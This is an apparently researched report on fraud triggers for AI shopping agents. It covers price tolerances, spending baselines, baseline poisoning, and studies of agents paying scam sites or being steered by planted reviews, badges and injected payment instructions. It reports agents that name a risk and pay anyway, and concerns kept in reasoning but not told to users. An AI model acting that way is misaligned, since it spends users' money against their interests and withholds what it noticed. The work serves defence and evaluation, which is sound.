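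Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required advertised prices for live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory charges, except government charges and shipping. In the first section's example, a service fee raised the price of a $60 concert ticket to $78. For a US concert, the advertised price should have included that fee, so the platform can set the tolerance for it at zero. A hotel's tax may still be added at checkout.

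Fees revealed late in checkout also influence people. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites experiments in which buyers who learned of fees late bought more, and others in which buyers tended to keep a choice they had made based on a low initial price even after learning the full cost. If such a fee pauses a purchase, the prompt should show the original total, the new total and the cheapest alternative, so that the user doesn't approve the increase just because the order is nearly finished.

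Exchange rates can change a total even when the shop's price doesn't. The software should compare prices in the seller's currency, so that a 4,500 yen order still matches when its dollar value moves from $30.00 to $30.40. If the shop switches the order from yen to dollars, the purchase should pause.

When an item sells out, a grocer may offer a substitute, such as another brand of milk, and the user can allow these in advance within a price limit. A missing item lowers the total, so a check for higher totals won't detect it, even though the remaining items may be useless without it. A shop may also split the order into two checkouts. *ActWithin* (2026), a study of payments delegated to agents, notes that AP2's condition on items doesn't by itself divide one permission between several checkouts, so the user might have to approve the order again.

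### A tolerance worked on one cart

A tolerance on the total needs both a relative and an absolute limit. A 5% limit alone would allow an extra $70 on a $1,400 laptop, and a $5 limit alone would allow an $8 cable to cost $13. Using whichever limit is smaller avoids both problems:

largest permitted rise = the smaller of $5 and 5% of the expected total

Suppose the example shopper's agent chooses a $38 water filter and a $22 wrench. With $6 for shipping and 8% tax on the items, the expected total is $70.80. Five percent of that is $3.54, which is less than $5, so the total may rise by up to $3.54. The table combines this limit with exact checks on the items, seller, fees and payment schedule.

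| What happens before payment | New total | Change | Total check | Exact checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The local tax rate is 8.5% | $71.10 | +$0.30 | Pass | Pass | Pays |
| Shipping rises to $9 | $73.80 | +$3.00 | Pass | Pass | Pays |
| Shipping rises to $14 | $78.80 | +$8.00 | Fail | Pass | Pauses |
| The shop adds $2.50 of untaxed "parcel protection" | $73.30 | +$2.50 | Pass | Fail | Pauses |
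| A $34 filter replaces the $38 one | $66.48 | −$4.32 | Pass | Fail | Pauses |
| The total rises to 1.2 times the original | $84.96 | +$14.16 | Fail | Pass | Pauses |

An agent needs both kinds of check because the total check misses the parcel protection and the cheaper filter, and the exact checks miss the inflated total that fooled most agents in WebDecept. The 5% and $5 limits are examples, and a platform could set its own by recording how much legitimate totals change between quote and payment. A wider limit would cause fewer false alarms but would let through more of the overcharges that were hard for Srivastava and Paul's detectors to distinguish from legitimate price changes.

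A 5% allowance on an $8 order is only 40 cents, so a $1 change in shipping would cause a pause. Allowing a change of at least $1 on every order would avoid this at little risk.

The software must compare the new total with the original record, not with the last version of the cart. If a shop raised the total by 3% at each of five refreshes, every increase would stay within a 5% limit, but the final total would be 16% higher than the original.

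A shop that knows the limits could also add an increase just under them to every order. If every shop did this, the example shopper, who spends about $11,900 a year, would lose less than $600. The platform can reduce this loss by adding up the unexplained increases at each shop and pausing the purchase once they pass a few dollars, just as it can use a merchant total to catch split purchases.

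## What happens to the record of normal spending when an agent does the shopping?

All three triggers other than the cart-change trigger depend on a baseline of the user's habits. An agent may look at more sellers than the user would, buy at three in the morning, split one order among several shops, make many small payments and reorder on a schedule. Some of these behaviors set off triggers on purchases the user wanted, and others hide purchases the user didn't want.

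### How shopping agents choose

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 AI models choose between two similar products in a simulated shop, in more than 80,000 trials (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*). Thirty people chose between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Advantage | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
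|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5 | 62 | 47 | 49 |
| Lower price | 9 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| Lower price, with equal ratings | Not tested | 76 | 20 | 75 |
| A line such as "best seller" or "free shipping" | 10 | 13 | 37 | 31 |

For people, only the effect of the added line was statistically significant. The models often reacted to a small difference almost as strongly as to a large one. A person who has bought filters from one shop for years might ignore a slightly better offer elsewhere, but an agent might take it every time. The agent would then buy from more first-time merchants, although the experiment compared products within one shop, not different shops.

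Other evidence suggests that agents are less extreme about price. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, presented Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight products at a time and randomly varied their position, price, rating and labels. The models' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for human shoppers. Position had a large effect that differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner, and telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

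The models also disagreed about what to buy. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices shifted substantially, and its preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A model update can therefore make a user's baseline outdated even if the user's habits haven't changed.

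Instructions can reduce some of this variation. In Cherep and colleagues' experiments, a stated preference, such as a tight budget, dominated the models' choices. An instruction to prefer familiar shops might also work, but the experiments tested only preferences about price, ratings and expert recommendations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among Amazon sellers and concluded that agents could be designed to counter Amazon's choice of default seller. Such an agent would buy from unfamiliar sellers more often, though on a familiar marketplace.

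### Which triggers fire too often and which go silent

| What the agent does | What fires too often | What goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Compares more sellers | First-time merchant, on honest shops | First-time merchant, on later orders from the many shops now in the baseline |
| Buys at odd hours | An issuer's check on the time of day | The same check, on a thief who buys at night |
| Divides an order among shops | First-time merchant, and an issuer's check on frequency | Unusual amount, because each part is small |
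| Makes many small payments | Unusual amount, on ordinary purchases | Unusual amount and fixed limits, on small payments that add up |
| Reorders on a schedule | Unusual amount, if identical payments narrow the normal range | All of them, on a reorder the user no longer needs |

Small payments distort the amount trigger because they count as purchases. Suppose the example shopper's agent also makes 200 payments a month of a few cents each, for data or software services. After a year, the record holds 240 ordinary purchases and 2,400 small payments. The conformal rule, which allows 1% of payments to pause, then sets its cut-off at the 26th largest amount, which is about $103 instead of $350. About 26 ordinary purchases a year would pause instead of two. The rule would still meet its 1% target, but nearly all the pauses would fall on ordinary purchases.

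A platform can keep an agent's small payments from distorting the record of normal spending by recording them separately and capping their total. Asking about each one isn't worthwhile, because Srivastava and Paul estimate that one human review costs about a dollar, 143 times the median payment of 0.7 cents in their data.

Scheduled reorders can fill the record with identical payments. If more than half of the payments are the same amount, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero, and the rule based on the median and the MAD pauses every purchase above that amount.

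Merchants' data suggests that agents' orders are also larger. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers merchants that use its fraud-prevention service, reports an average of $218 for agents' orders this peak season and $98 for direct purchases. These orders came from different shoppers, who may delegate their more expensive purchases, so the figures don't show that an agent spends more on the same list. If the example shopper's typical purchase rose in the same proportion, to about $67, roughly 5% of purchases would exceed the $350 cut-off. The amount trigger would then raise one false alarm a month instead of two a year.

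There is less evidence about categories. According to a newsletter from Webscale (2026), the e-commerce company Shopify said in August that 75% of purchases attributed to AI fell outside its top 100 product categories. The newsletter doesn't give the share for other purchases, so the figure may reflect Shopify's range of goods more than how agents shop.

### When automation itself looks suspicious

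An issuer or merchant may treat a purchase as risky just because a person didn't make it. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch) describes a score that Stripe now gives to payments on its checkout page, which estimates the likelihood that a malicious bot made them. A shop can use the score to block automated purchases of limited-edition goods or to review orders placed in quick succession. The score is meant to distinguish malicious bots from customers' agents, which is difficult because both are software and can act fast.

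Payment companies have a reason to look for bots. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. It doesn't report what share of all transactions these were, so an automated purchase could still be far more likely to be legitimate than malicious.

FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* says that payment speed is useless as a warning sign when agents shop, because an authorised agent can legitimately make hundreds of payments in seconds. FICO, which sells fraud-scoring software, also says that today's models were trained on data with no agent purchases and that nobody yet has a baseline for normal agent behaviour. That could change quickly, as Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in late November as in the 2025 peak season.

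Missing information can also lower a fraud score. *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data*, from Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, explains that when an agent places the order, signals from the device, the connection and the way a person types or taps disappear or become generic. When Riskified tested OpenAI's Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, 34% of the data its models normally use was missing. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* reports that the test included approved orders that a competent system should have declined.

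If the issuer declines a purchase, the user may not know why. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* gives the example of an agent whose reorder of household goods is declined because the pattern looks unusual. The user never sees a checkout page, so the platform should report the decline and let the user retry.

Some payment arrangements also keep the merchant out of the issuer's record of normal spending. Stripe pays some shops with a one-time virtual card and then charges the same amount to the customer's own card, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. If the second charge appears under Stripe's name, the issuer would see one familiar payee even if the agent had bought from ten different shops, and its check for first-time merchants would not be triggered.

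### Two pauses a month become four

Suppose the example shopper's agent compares more sellers, which raises the share of purchases from new merchants from 10% to 20%. At 20 purchases a month, the first-time merchant trigger fires four times a month instead of two. If the agent also splits orders, so that the same shopping takes 30 payments, the trigger fires six times.

A longer history wouldn't reduce the pauses for new merchants. An amount trigger can adjust to the agent spending more than the person did, but a merchant the shopper has never used is new however many others are in the record. The platform's own checks on merchants would help more. If they cleared 80% of new shops, as in the earlier example, four pauses a month would fall to about ten a year.

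The agent also adds 48 merchants a year to the baseline instead of 24. Most of them will have sold the shopper only one item, but all of them can receive more orders without setting off the trigger. The user therefore gets more prompts at first and less protection later.

### How an unwanted purchase becomes normal

Contamination means that unwanted purchases enter the baseline and make similar ones look normal. It happens easily if every approved or unnoticed purchase counts.

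Suppose a platform lets an agent order from a familiar shop without a pause if the order costs no more than 1.5 times the largest earlier one there. The shopper approves an $8 cable. The shop's next order can then cost $12 without a pause, the one after that $18, then $27 and so on. After nine such orders, the shop has received about $900, including $307 for the ninth. The tenth, at $461, would pause because it exceeds the shopper's overall cut-off of $350.

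Security researchers have tried the same method on other detectors. *BEBP* (2018) describes an attack on software that detects network intrusions. The attacker repeatedly adds data that the software accepts but that lies close to its limit. Each time the software retrains, the limit moves a little closer to the attacks the detector should catch.

Gradual poisoning doesn't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested a different type of detector on artificial signals. A series of small steps could shift the detector, but larger attacks always raised an alert along the way. Whether gradual poisoning works on a shopping detector also depends on the detector's design.

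A cut-off set at the average plus three standard deviations is easy to shift, because a purchase just below it raises both the average and the standard deviation. If one of the shopper's 20 monthly purchases were always just below the cut-off, it would rise from $244 to about $300 in a year. With one such purchase a week, it would reach about $600. Under the conformal rule, the cut-off is an amount already in the record. Adding purchases below it can't raise it, so it can rise only when a paused purchase is approved.

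### Letting only confirmed purchases update the record

The obvious defence is to update the baseline only with purchases the user has confirmed. In the cable example, the limit would stay at $12 until the user confirmed a larger order, so each increase would need a prompt.

The rule gives no protection to a user who approves prompts without reading them. Suppose the shopper reads one prompt in ten and rejects a bad order whenever they read it. The chance that all nine rising orders go through is 0.9⁹, or 39%, compared with 100% when unnoticed purchases count toward the record. But a dishonest shop no longer gains anything by starting small, because it could propose the $307 order straight away and have a 90% chance of approval.

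The conformal rule also weakens when shoppers approve purchases without reading the requests. If the shopper's two largest purchases were $475 and $350, approving a $600 order would raise the cut-off from $350 to $475, and approving another at $700 would raise it to $600.

A platform can separate approving a purchase from counting it as normal spending. Tapping "approve" would allow only that purchase. Once a month, after the goods have arrived, the platform would list the new shops and unusually large orders and ask the user which ones to treat as normal, with nothing selected in advance. A user who ignores the list would face some repeated pauses but wouldn't loosen the triggers by accident.

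The rule has another flaw if a platform applies it literally. Most purchases that users confirm are ones the trigger paused, so the record would gain large purchases and almost no ordinary ones. After three years, the example shopper's conformal cut-off would be the second largest of all 960 purchases, typically about $550, and the trigger would pause only 0.2% of purchases instead of 0.83%. It would miss more bad purchases even though the shopper had read every prompt.

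Adding ordinary purchases to the record of amounts automatically is safer if the platform uses a rule, like the conformal one, whose cut-off those purchases can't raise. The user should have to deliberately confirm anything that loosens a trigger, such as marking a new merchant as familiar, raising the limit at a known shop or adding an amount above the cut-off to the record.

### A separate baseline for each agent

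Recording each agent's purchases separately from the person's protects both records. The issuer could still notice a thief's night-time spending on the physical card, because the agent's night-time orders wouldn't have made such spending look normal. Hogan Lovells' lawyers similarly recommend transaction limits for each credential and each agent provider.

A separate baseline for each agent takes time to build. If the shopper divided purchases evenly between two agents, the conformal rule would need ten months of purchases instead of five. Partial pooling with the records of other people who use the same agent would shorten the wait. The list of familiar merchants should stay shared, since otherwise the shopper's regular grocer would count as new for every agent.

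The payment companies must also know which purchases an agent made. Mastercard says that the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant could all see that an agent was buying in Australia's first Agent Pay purchases, which included cinema tickets bought with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce*, Visa has announced an Agent Score and an Agentic Directory to help merchants and issuers recognise approved agents.

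Many agents still shop without such identification. Only 20% of the agent orders Forter recorded in the week of November 23 used a commerce protocol. The others presumably went through ordinary checkout pages, where the merchant has to infer that the buyer is software. Mint reports that executives at several large banks find agents difficult or impossible to spot, and Hogan Lovells warns that attackers will imitate whatever passes as human. NatWest and Bank of America are among the banks asking for clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. An agent platform doesn't have trouble identifying its own agents.

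### Probation, forgetting and drift detection

During a probation period, every purchase by a new agent pauses. In a month of probation, the example shopper would get 20 prompts, and the platform would learn which shops, hours and amounts are normal for the agent. The platform would learn little about the agent's mistakes, because there is only a 2% chance that at least one of the 20 purchases would be unwanted.

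A change of model could require a new probation period, as the Gemini update shows. If a provider changed models every three months, a month of probation each time would mean approving a third of all purchases by hand. An option that takes less work is to give the old and new models the same shopping tasks and restart probation only if their choices differ noticeably.

Forgetting old purchases lets the baseline follow a new agent or a new habit, but it also makes the baseline easier for an attacker to shift. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) considers an attacker who can add data to a detector's record but can't alter what is already there. A dishonest shop is in much the same position. The paper examines detectors that keep a fixed number of recent data points, whereas earlier work had assumed that they keep everything. In a one-year record of 240 purchases,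 each new purchase has a weight of 1/240 in the average. In a ten-year record of 2,400 purchases, the weight is 1/2,400, so a shop would need about ten times as many orders to move the average equally far. An honest change in the shopper's habits would also take about ten times as long to register.

Drift detection compares recent purchases with older ones and raises an alert when they differ. For the example shopper, a platform could count first purchases over three months. At the old rate of 10%, it would expect six in 60 purchases, and it might raise an alert at 11 or more. If the rate hadn't changed, chance would still trigger an alert in about 3% of quarters. If the agent had doubled the rate to 20%, the platform would have a 68% chance of raising an alert in the first quarter. If it missed the change then, the shopper would have twice the pauses for at least six months before the platform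 noticed.

A drift alert wouldn't show whether the agent has a new model, the shopper has moved house, or a thief controls the account. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an attacker who adds a consistent false pattern can avoid outlier checks and cause a false drift alert, misleading a system that adapts automatically. The platform should therefore show the user what has changed before it updates the baseline.

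### Judging a purchase against the request

Issuers may be able to do some of this checking. Mint reports that the agentic tokens from Visa and Mastercard can carry information about what the consumer wants, the spending limits and whether the agent is trusted.

How well a purchase can be checked against the user's request depends on how specific the request is. Software can check a price or a delivery date exactly, but deciding whether a product is "a good replacement" takes a language model, which can make mistakes. The platform also has to store the user's original words where the agent can't edit them. Longer requests would make the check more precise but would take up the time that delegating was supposed to save.

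Standing instructions, such as to keep the kitchen stocked, still need the baseline of normal spending. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* lists buying and replenishing consumables among the purchases best suited to agents, so the orders most likely to run without a prompt also depend most on the baseline.

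## Do the triggers catch scam merchants and purchases induced by prompt injection?

A trigger can catch an unwanted purchase only if the purchase differs from what the user normally buys or from what they asked for. A payment to a fake shop differs because the shop is new to the user. If a planted review leads the agent to a different product in a shop the user already knows, there may be nothing unusual to detect. Researchers tested both situations in 2026, but mostly on agents without any outside check.

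### How often agents pay scam websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones as working copies, because real scam sites disappear quickly and an agent tested on a live one could hand over real money. The copies cover 26 languages and include shops, rentals, job offers and investment platforms. Each run began on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying a product. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as confirming a payment.

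The six agents each tried 377 tasks on the scam sites.

| Model | Deceived on scam sites | Stopped and warned the user | Completed tasks on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% |

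Most of these are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the flagship models might do better.

The agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They paid in 31% of runs where the seller couldn't or wouldn't deliver the goods, which is the usual fake-shop scam.

The amounts in the test were often ordinary, such as an $8 fee to activate a work account, a $150 rental deposit and a $200 investment. All three are below the example shopper's $350 cut-off for unusual amounts, and the $8 fee would also pass a fixed $100 limit.

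In 45% of the deceived runs, the agent named a specific risk and went ahead anyway. One agent questioned a site's request to send a $150 deposit to a private owner through Zelle, a bank-transfer service. It then sent the money, although the site stated that the deposit would not count toward the rent. Agents that continued despite a concern usually gave the user's request as the reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval of fees the user had never heard of.

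A platform could pause the purchase whenever the agent mentions such a risk, but this would have stopped fewer than half of the deceived runs. The software would also need access to the model's reasoning, because in 164 of the 220 deceived runs where the agent raised a concern near the end, the concern appeared in its reasoning but not in its messages. Wu and colleagues don't report how often agents raise similar concerns on legitimate sites, so the rule's false-alarm rate is unknown.

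A check on the payment method would be simpler. Of the 363 scam sites, 167 (46%) directed the payment to a personal account or to a channel outside the normal checkout. The sites were chosen to cover many kinds of fraud, so this share isn't an estimate of how common the practice is among scam sites. But few honest shops ask for payment this way, and ordinary software can detect such requests without judging whether the site looks trustworthy.

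### A warning sentence compared with a first-time merchant trigger

Wu and colleagues also tested adding "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details" to the user's request. For the three models tested, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, this warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points. On payment tasks, the share of deceived runs fell from 34% to 2%. Completion on legitimate sites fell by 3 points, or five of 159 runs. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

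In WebDecept, every agent that reached the page with the altered cart went ahead despite a mild warning. ScamWorld gave agents more to find, because it ensured that every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, such as an impossible return or a deposit that didn't count toward the price. About half of the original pages already contained such a sign, at least in part, and ScamWorld added one to the rest. A fake shop in the real world may show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive.

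Wu and colleagues found that the scam sites that were hardest to detect looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. Thirteen sites deceived all six agents, and 186 deceived none. The odds of deception were more than twice as high when the site had a plausible web address under its own brand.

A first-time merchant trigger relies on the shopper's purchase history, which a scam shop can't fake the way it can fake a logo, reviews or a checkout page. Almost every site in ScamWorld would be new to almost every user, so a trigger that compared exact web addresses would have close to 100% recall there. It would miss the cases described earlier, such as a new seller on a familiar marketplace or a thief who has taken over a familiar shop's website.

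For the trigger to match the warning's result on payment tasks, users would have to reject about 94% of the scam purchases it paused. The trigger would also pause purchases at any of the 53 legitimate sites the user had not bought from before. The warning adds almost no overhead and works when a site shows signs of being a scam, so it makes sense to use it on every purchase and keep the trigger for sites that look normal.

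Blocklists are too slow to fill this gap. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. A platform that vets merchants should treat a site missing from a blocklist as unknown rather than safe. It should also run the check itself instead of leaving it to the agent, because neither Kimi K3 nor Qwen3.8 Flash looked at other websites in 100 runs, although the researchers allowed it.

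### Planted instructions inside a familiar shop

Criminals already write prompt injections to try to get money from AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found on live web pages. One contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents that can pay. The other was meant to send the agent to a donation page on Stripe.

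Signed mandates don't prevent this because, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out, they don't protect the reasoning that produced them. A first-time merchant trigger could catch both Forcepoint examples because the money would go to someone the user has never paid. But it would miss them if the wallet recorded only "PayPal" or "Stripe" as the payee.

An attacker can also profit from an order at a shop the user knows. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated online shop where the attacker could change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller controls, such as a product review and its rating. It tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often a planted review achieved the attacker's aim.

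| What the review made the agent do | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, Gemini | What could pause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the attacker's product instead | 86% | 69% | 94% | 58% | Often nothing |
| Change the delivery address or a similar order detail | 8% | 83% | 46% | 85% | A check for new addresses |
| Place three separate orders | 0% | 75% | 0% | 42% | A merchant total, or a check for duplicates |

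The first two rows each average two versions of the attack. The address attack is easy to detect because few people change their delivery address often, and Hogan Lovells' lawyers already recommend extra checks for it. Repeated orders also leave a clear pattern in the record.

An injection that only changes which product the agent buys leaves much less evidence. Suppose the example shopper asks for a well-reviewed water filter from a regular hardware shop, and a planted review leads the agent from a $38 filter to one for $46. The shop and the category are in the baseline, and the price is normal. The cart doesn't change, because the agent reads the review before it chooses. A novelty trigger therefore has zero recall here, and an amount trigger would fire only if the product were far more expensive.

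The attack also works better when the purchase looks more normal. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, when the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, BrowserUse bought it in 71% of runs and NanoBrowser in 79%. When it was in a different category, the shares fell to 31% and 28%. A trigger for unusual categories would catch only the different-category version, which succeeds less often.

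A product image can have the same effect as a review. The researchers had BrowserUse with GPT-5 choose among three packs of Diet Pepsi. The agent chose the 15-pack in 10% of runs, and in 77% when they added a false bestseller badge to its picture. When the pack with the badge also had a low rating, the agent chose it in 23% of runs.

These rates partly reflect how much freedom the user gave the agent. In some tasks, the user let the agent buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. On one such task, the attack succeeded in 78% of runs. The rate fell to 66% without permission to complete the purchase with the account's saved details, and to 61% without the mention of time pressure. Both models date from 2025, and the researchers tested no defences, so newer agents may do better.

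An exact check would pause the purchase if the shopper had named a particular filter model, but not if they had asked for "the best-reviewed filter". The shopper may not regret the substitute. Wang and colleagues note that the shopper may still get an acceptable product, while the sellers the agent passed over lose the sale.

### What detectors outside the agent caught

Srivastava and Paul tested outside checks directly in Agentic Commerce Bench, published in September 2026. They work for Gordon AI, an agent-payments company, and wrote both the attacks and the detectors. Commercial interest is less likely to have shaped the results, because most of them are unfavourable to the detectors.

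The benchmark has twenty classes of attack, and the researchers modelled its very small simulated payments on 1,068 real ones for online services. They set the detectors' cut-offs on clean traffic so that no more than a chosen share of it, the review budget, would go to review. With a budget of 10%, the detectors flagged 6.5% of the clean traffic in the test.

The table lists the classes closest to a shopping agent's triggers.

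| Attack | Closest trigger | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A payment above the agent's own limit | Unusual amount | 90% |
| Payments that grow step by step | Unusual amount | 89% |
| One payment split into several | Rolling total | 53% |
| Extra charges revealed in stages | Cart change | 43% |
| Many payments in a short time | Frequency | 11% |
| Money sent to a substituted payee | First-time merchant | 6% |
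| A purchase outside the agent's usual field | Unusual category | 3% |
| A genuine seller charging 15% to 70% too much | Price compared with the quote | 3% |
| An invented fee | Cart change | 0% |
| Payments spread over changing payees | First-time merchant | 0% |

Eight of the twenty classes were flagged at about 6.5% or less, which is no more often than clean traffic. Each class had only about 30 examples, so its flag rate can be off by 19 percentage points, but the gap between 90% and 3% is too large to be due to chance.

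The low figures for new payees and categories don't show that a household's triggers would fail. The detectors combined all their evidence into one score with one cut-off, so a single unusual fact might not be enough to flag a payment. A first-time merchant trigger pauses whenever the merchant is new. The detectors also had no independent record of each seller's past behaviour or prices. The researchers consider this the most valuable evidence they left unused, because a patient seller can't change it without changing the advertised price for every buyer.

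The figures for overcharging and invented fees may also be too pessimistic for ordinary shops. In the modelled payment system, the seller names a price and the agent pays before receiving anything. A checkout standard such as UCP gives the software the cart and quoted total that the cart-change trigger needs to compare with the final amount.

Checks on payment data alone flagged 5% of the cases in which the agent had followed an injected instruction, a smaller share than they flagged in clean traffic. Adding checks on the agent's stated reasoning raised the share to 38%. Garak, a widely used security scanner that looks for attempts to make a model ignore its rules, flagged none of the four classes of attack tested that involve the agent's reasoning, although it did flag a standard attack included as a control.

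A simulation by an American Express author found a much better balance. The system in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* combines a fraud score with rules about what each agent may do. It rejected every payment outside the agent's permitted scope. It detected 72% of payments by compromised agents (genuine agents that an attacker had manipulated or taken over) and approved 27%. It rejected or sent for review only 1% of legitimate payments.

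The data combined simulated agents and attacks with a synthetic set of card payments, in which fraudulent payments were generally larger than legitimate ones. A $46 filter bought in place of a $38 one wouldn't stand out by its price, so 72% is probably too optimistic for steered purchases.

### When a review costs more than it saves

Catching more attacks means more reviews. Srivastava and Paul found these results for their detectors on payment data:

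| Review budget | Recall over all attacks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

Raising the budget from 5% to 10% caught no more attacks, so an operator should test several budgets before choosing one.

Assuming a human review costs $1, the researchers calculated that running the detectors on their test traffic would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at 10 cents per review, the cost would exceed the value of the payments. Reviews start to save more than they cost when the median payment is about 5 cents. When the median payment is above about 50 cents, most of the remaining cost comes from attacks the detectors miss.

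The 5-cent figure doesn't apply to a household, because the test traffic contained unusually many bad payments. Of its 3,000 sessions, 646 were attacks and another 533 contained accidental losses, such as paying twice after a failed payment. Only one in 1,000 of the example shopper's purchases is unwanted.

With 6.5% of purchases flagged and 44% recall, the shopper would pay 6.5 cents in review costs per purchase to catch 0.044% of purchases. Reviews would break even at an average purchase of about $148. With 1% flagged and 26% recall, the break-even average falls to about $38, which is below the shopper's average of $49. These figures assume that the shopper rejects every bad purchase they review and gets no refund for the ones they miss. If the shopper can get refunds or approves some bad purchases, the average purchase would have to be larger to break even.

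### Five attacks and the triggers that would pause them

The table applies the triggers to five invented attacks on the example shopper. The fixed limit is $100, and the cut-off for unusual amounts is $350 unless the table gives another baseline.

| Attack | First-time merchant | Unusual category | Unusual amount | Cart change | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new fake shop offers a $38 water filter | Pauses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
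| A planted review on a familiar marketplace leads the agent to a $46 filter | Pauses only if the platform checks each seller and this one is new | Passes | Passes | Pauses only if the user named a product | Passes |
| A familiar shop charges $45 for a filter that used to cost $30 | Passes | Passes | Pauses only with a baseline for that product | Pauses only if the price rose after the agent chose | Passes |
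| Planted text makes the agent buy a $200 gift card at the usual supermarket | Passes | Pauses only if the trigger sees the items | Pauses only with a baseline for that shop | Passes if the agent chose the card itself | Pauses |
| A familiar shop adds a $7 monthly membership to a $38 order | Passes | Passes | Passes | Pauses only if the cart lists the membership | Passes |

Only the first-time merchant trigger pauses a purchase from the fake shop without further conditions, because the shop's owner has to get the money into an account they control, and the shopper has normally never paid that account. Someone who plants a review needs only a sale through an existing shop, so the payment may be the same as for an honest purchase.

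The fixed limit is useful against the gift card because the shop and its category code look normal. The attacker could avoid the limit by choosing a $90 card. A baseline for that shop would also miss the smaller card, because the usual supermarket order is about $90. A rule that always pauses for gift cards would catch both cards, provided the software has access to the list of items.

The best evidence of an overcharge is the price of the same product elsewhere, or at the same shop last month. The cart comparison can't detect the overcharge if the shop raised the price before the agent looked, because the agent chose the product at the higher price.

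The membership is the hardest to stop after the first order. The shop collects later payments by charging the saved card, so the agent makes no purchase and the platform has nothing to pause. Only the issuer can see those charges, and a $7 charge looks normal to it. In one ScamWorld run, an agent opened the terms mentioned in a course page's small print, found a $29 monthly subscription, and stopped before paying. A platform can't rely on agents to do this, since the agent opened an information, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 deceived runs. Paying with a one-time card number, as Link allows, should block later charges whether or not anyone reads the terms.

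### What the user can judge when asked

A fake shop's name may make the prompt look safe. Wu and colleagues describe a real case from 2026 in which a sponsored Google result led to a fake store using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. It offered a television on wheels for A$124.25. The store's address ended in ".shop", while the real Australian chain uses aldi.com.au and doesn't sell such a television. A prompt that says "Buy a TV from ALDI for A$124.25?" omits the web address, which is the most useful clue. A better prompt would include the full address, a notice that the shopper has never paid this store, and the chain's real address if the platform knows it.

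Even then, the shopper may not know whether an unfamiliar shop is honest. ScamWorld had no human participants, so it gives no evidence that people would judge the sites better than the agents did. The platform's own checks on merchants therefore still matter.

A separate model can help with those checks. When Wu and colleagues asked the same six models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. They wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites, depending on the model. If the platform asked this question about each of the example shopper's 24 new merchants a year and paused only when the model suspected a scam, a 9% error rate would mean about two false alarms a year. The models may be less likely to catch a well-made fake shop, which may not show signs of fraud as clearly as the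 test sites did. They also correctly identified the method of fraud on only a third to a half of the sites they assessed, so their explanations may not tell the shopper what to look for.

The prompt needs to show different information for the other attacks. Shoppers can quickly judge an overcharge when they see the last price paid and the current price elsewhere. For the membership, the prompt should show the $84 annual cost beside the $7 monthly charge. A gift card is the easiest case because the shopper knows whether they asked for one.

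A purchase steered by a planted review is harder to judge because the agent may pass on the attacker's argument. If the review falsely claims that the filter the shopper asked for is out of stock, the agent may give that as its reason for choosing another, and the shopper has no cause to doubt it. The software should check the claim against the shop's own stock data and show the shopper's original request next to the product in the cart. The shopper can then see that the filter has changed and that the one they wanted is still for sale.

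## How many false alarms do the triggers raise, and what does each one cost?

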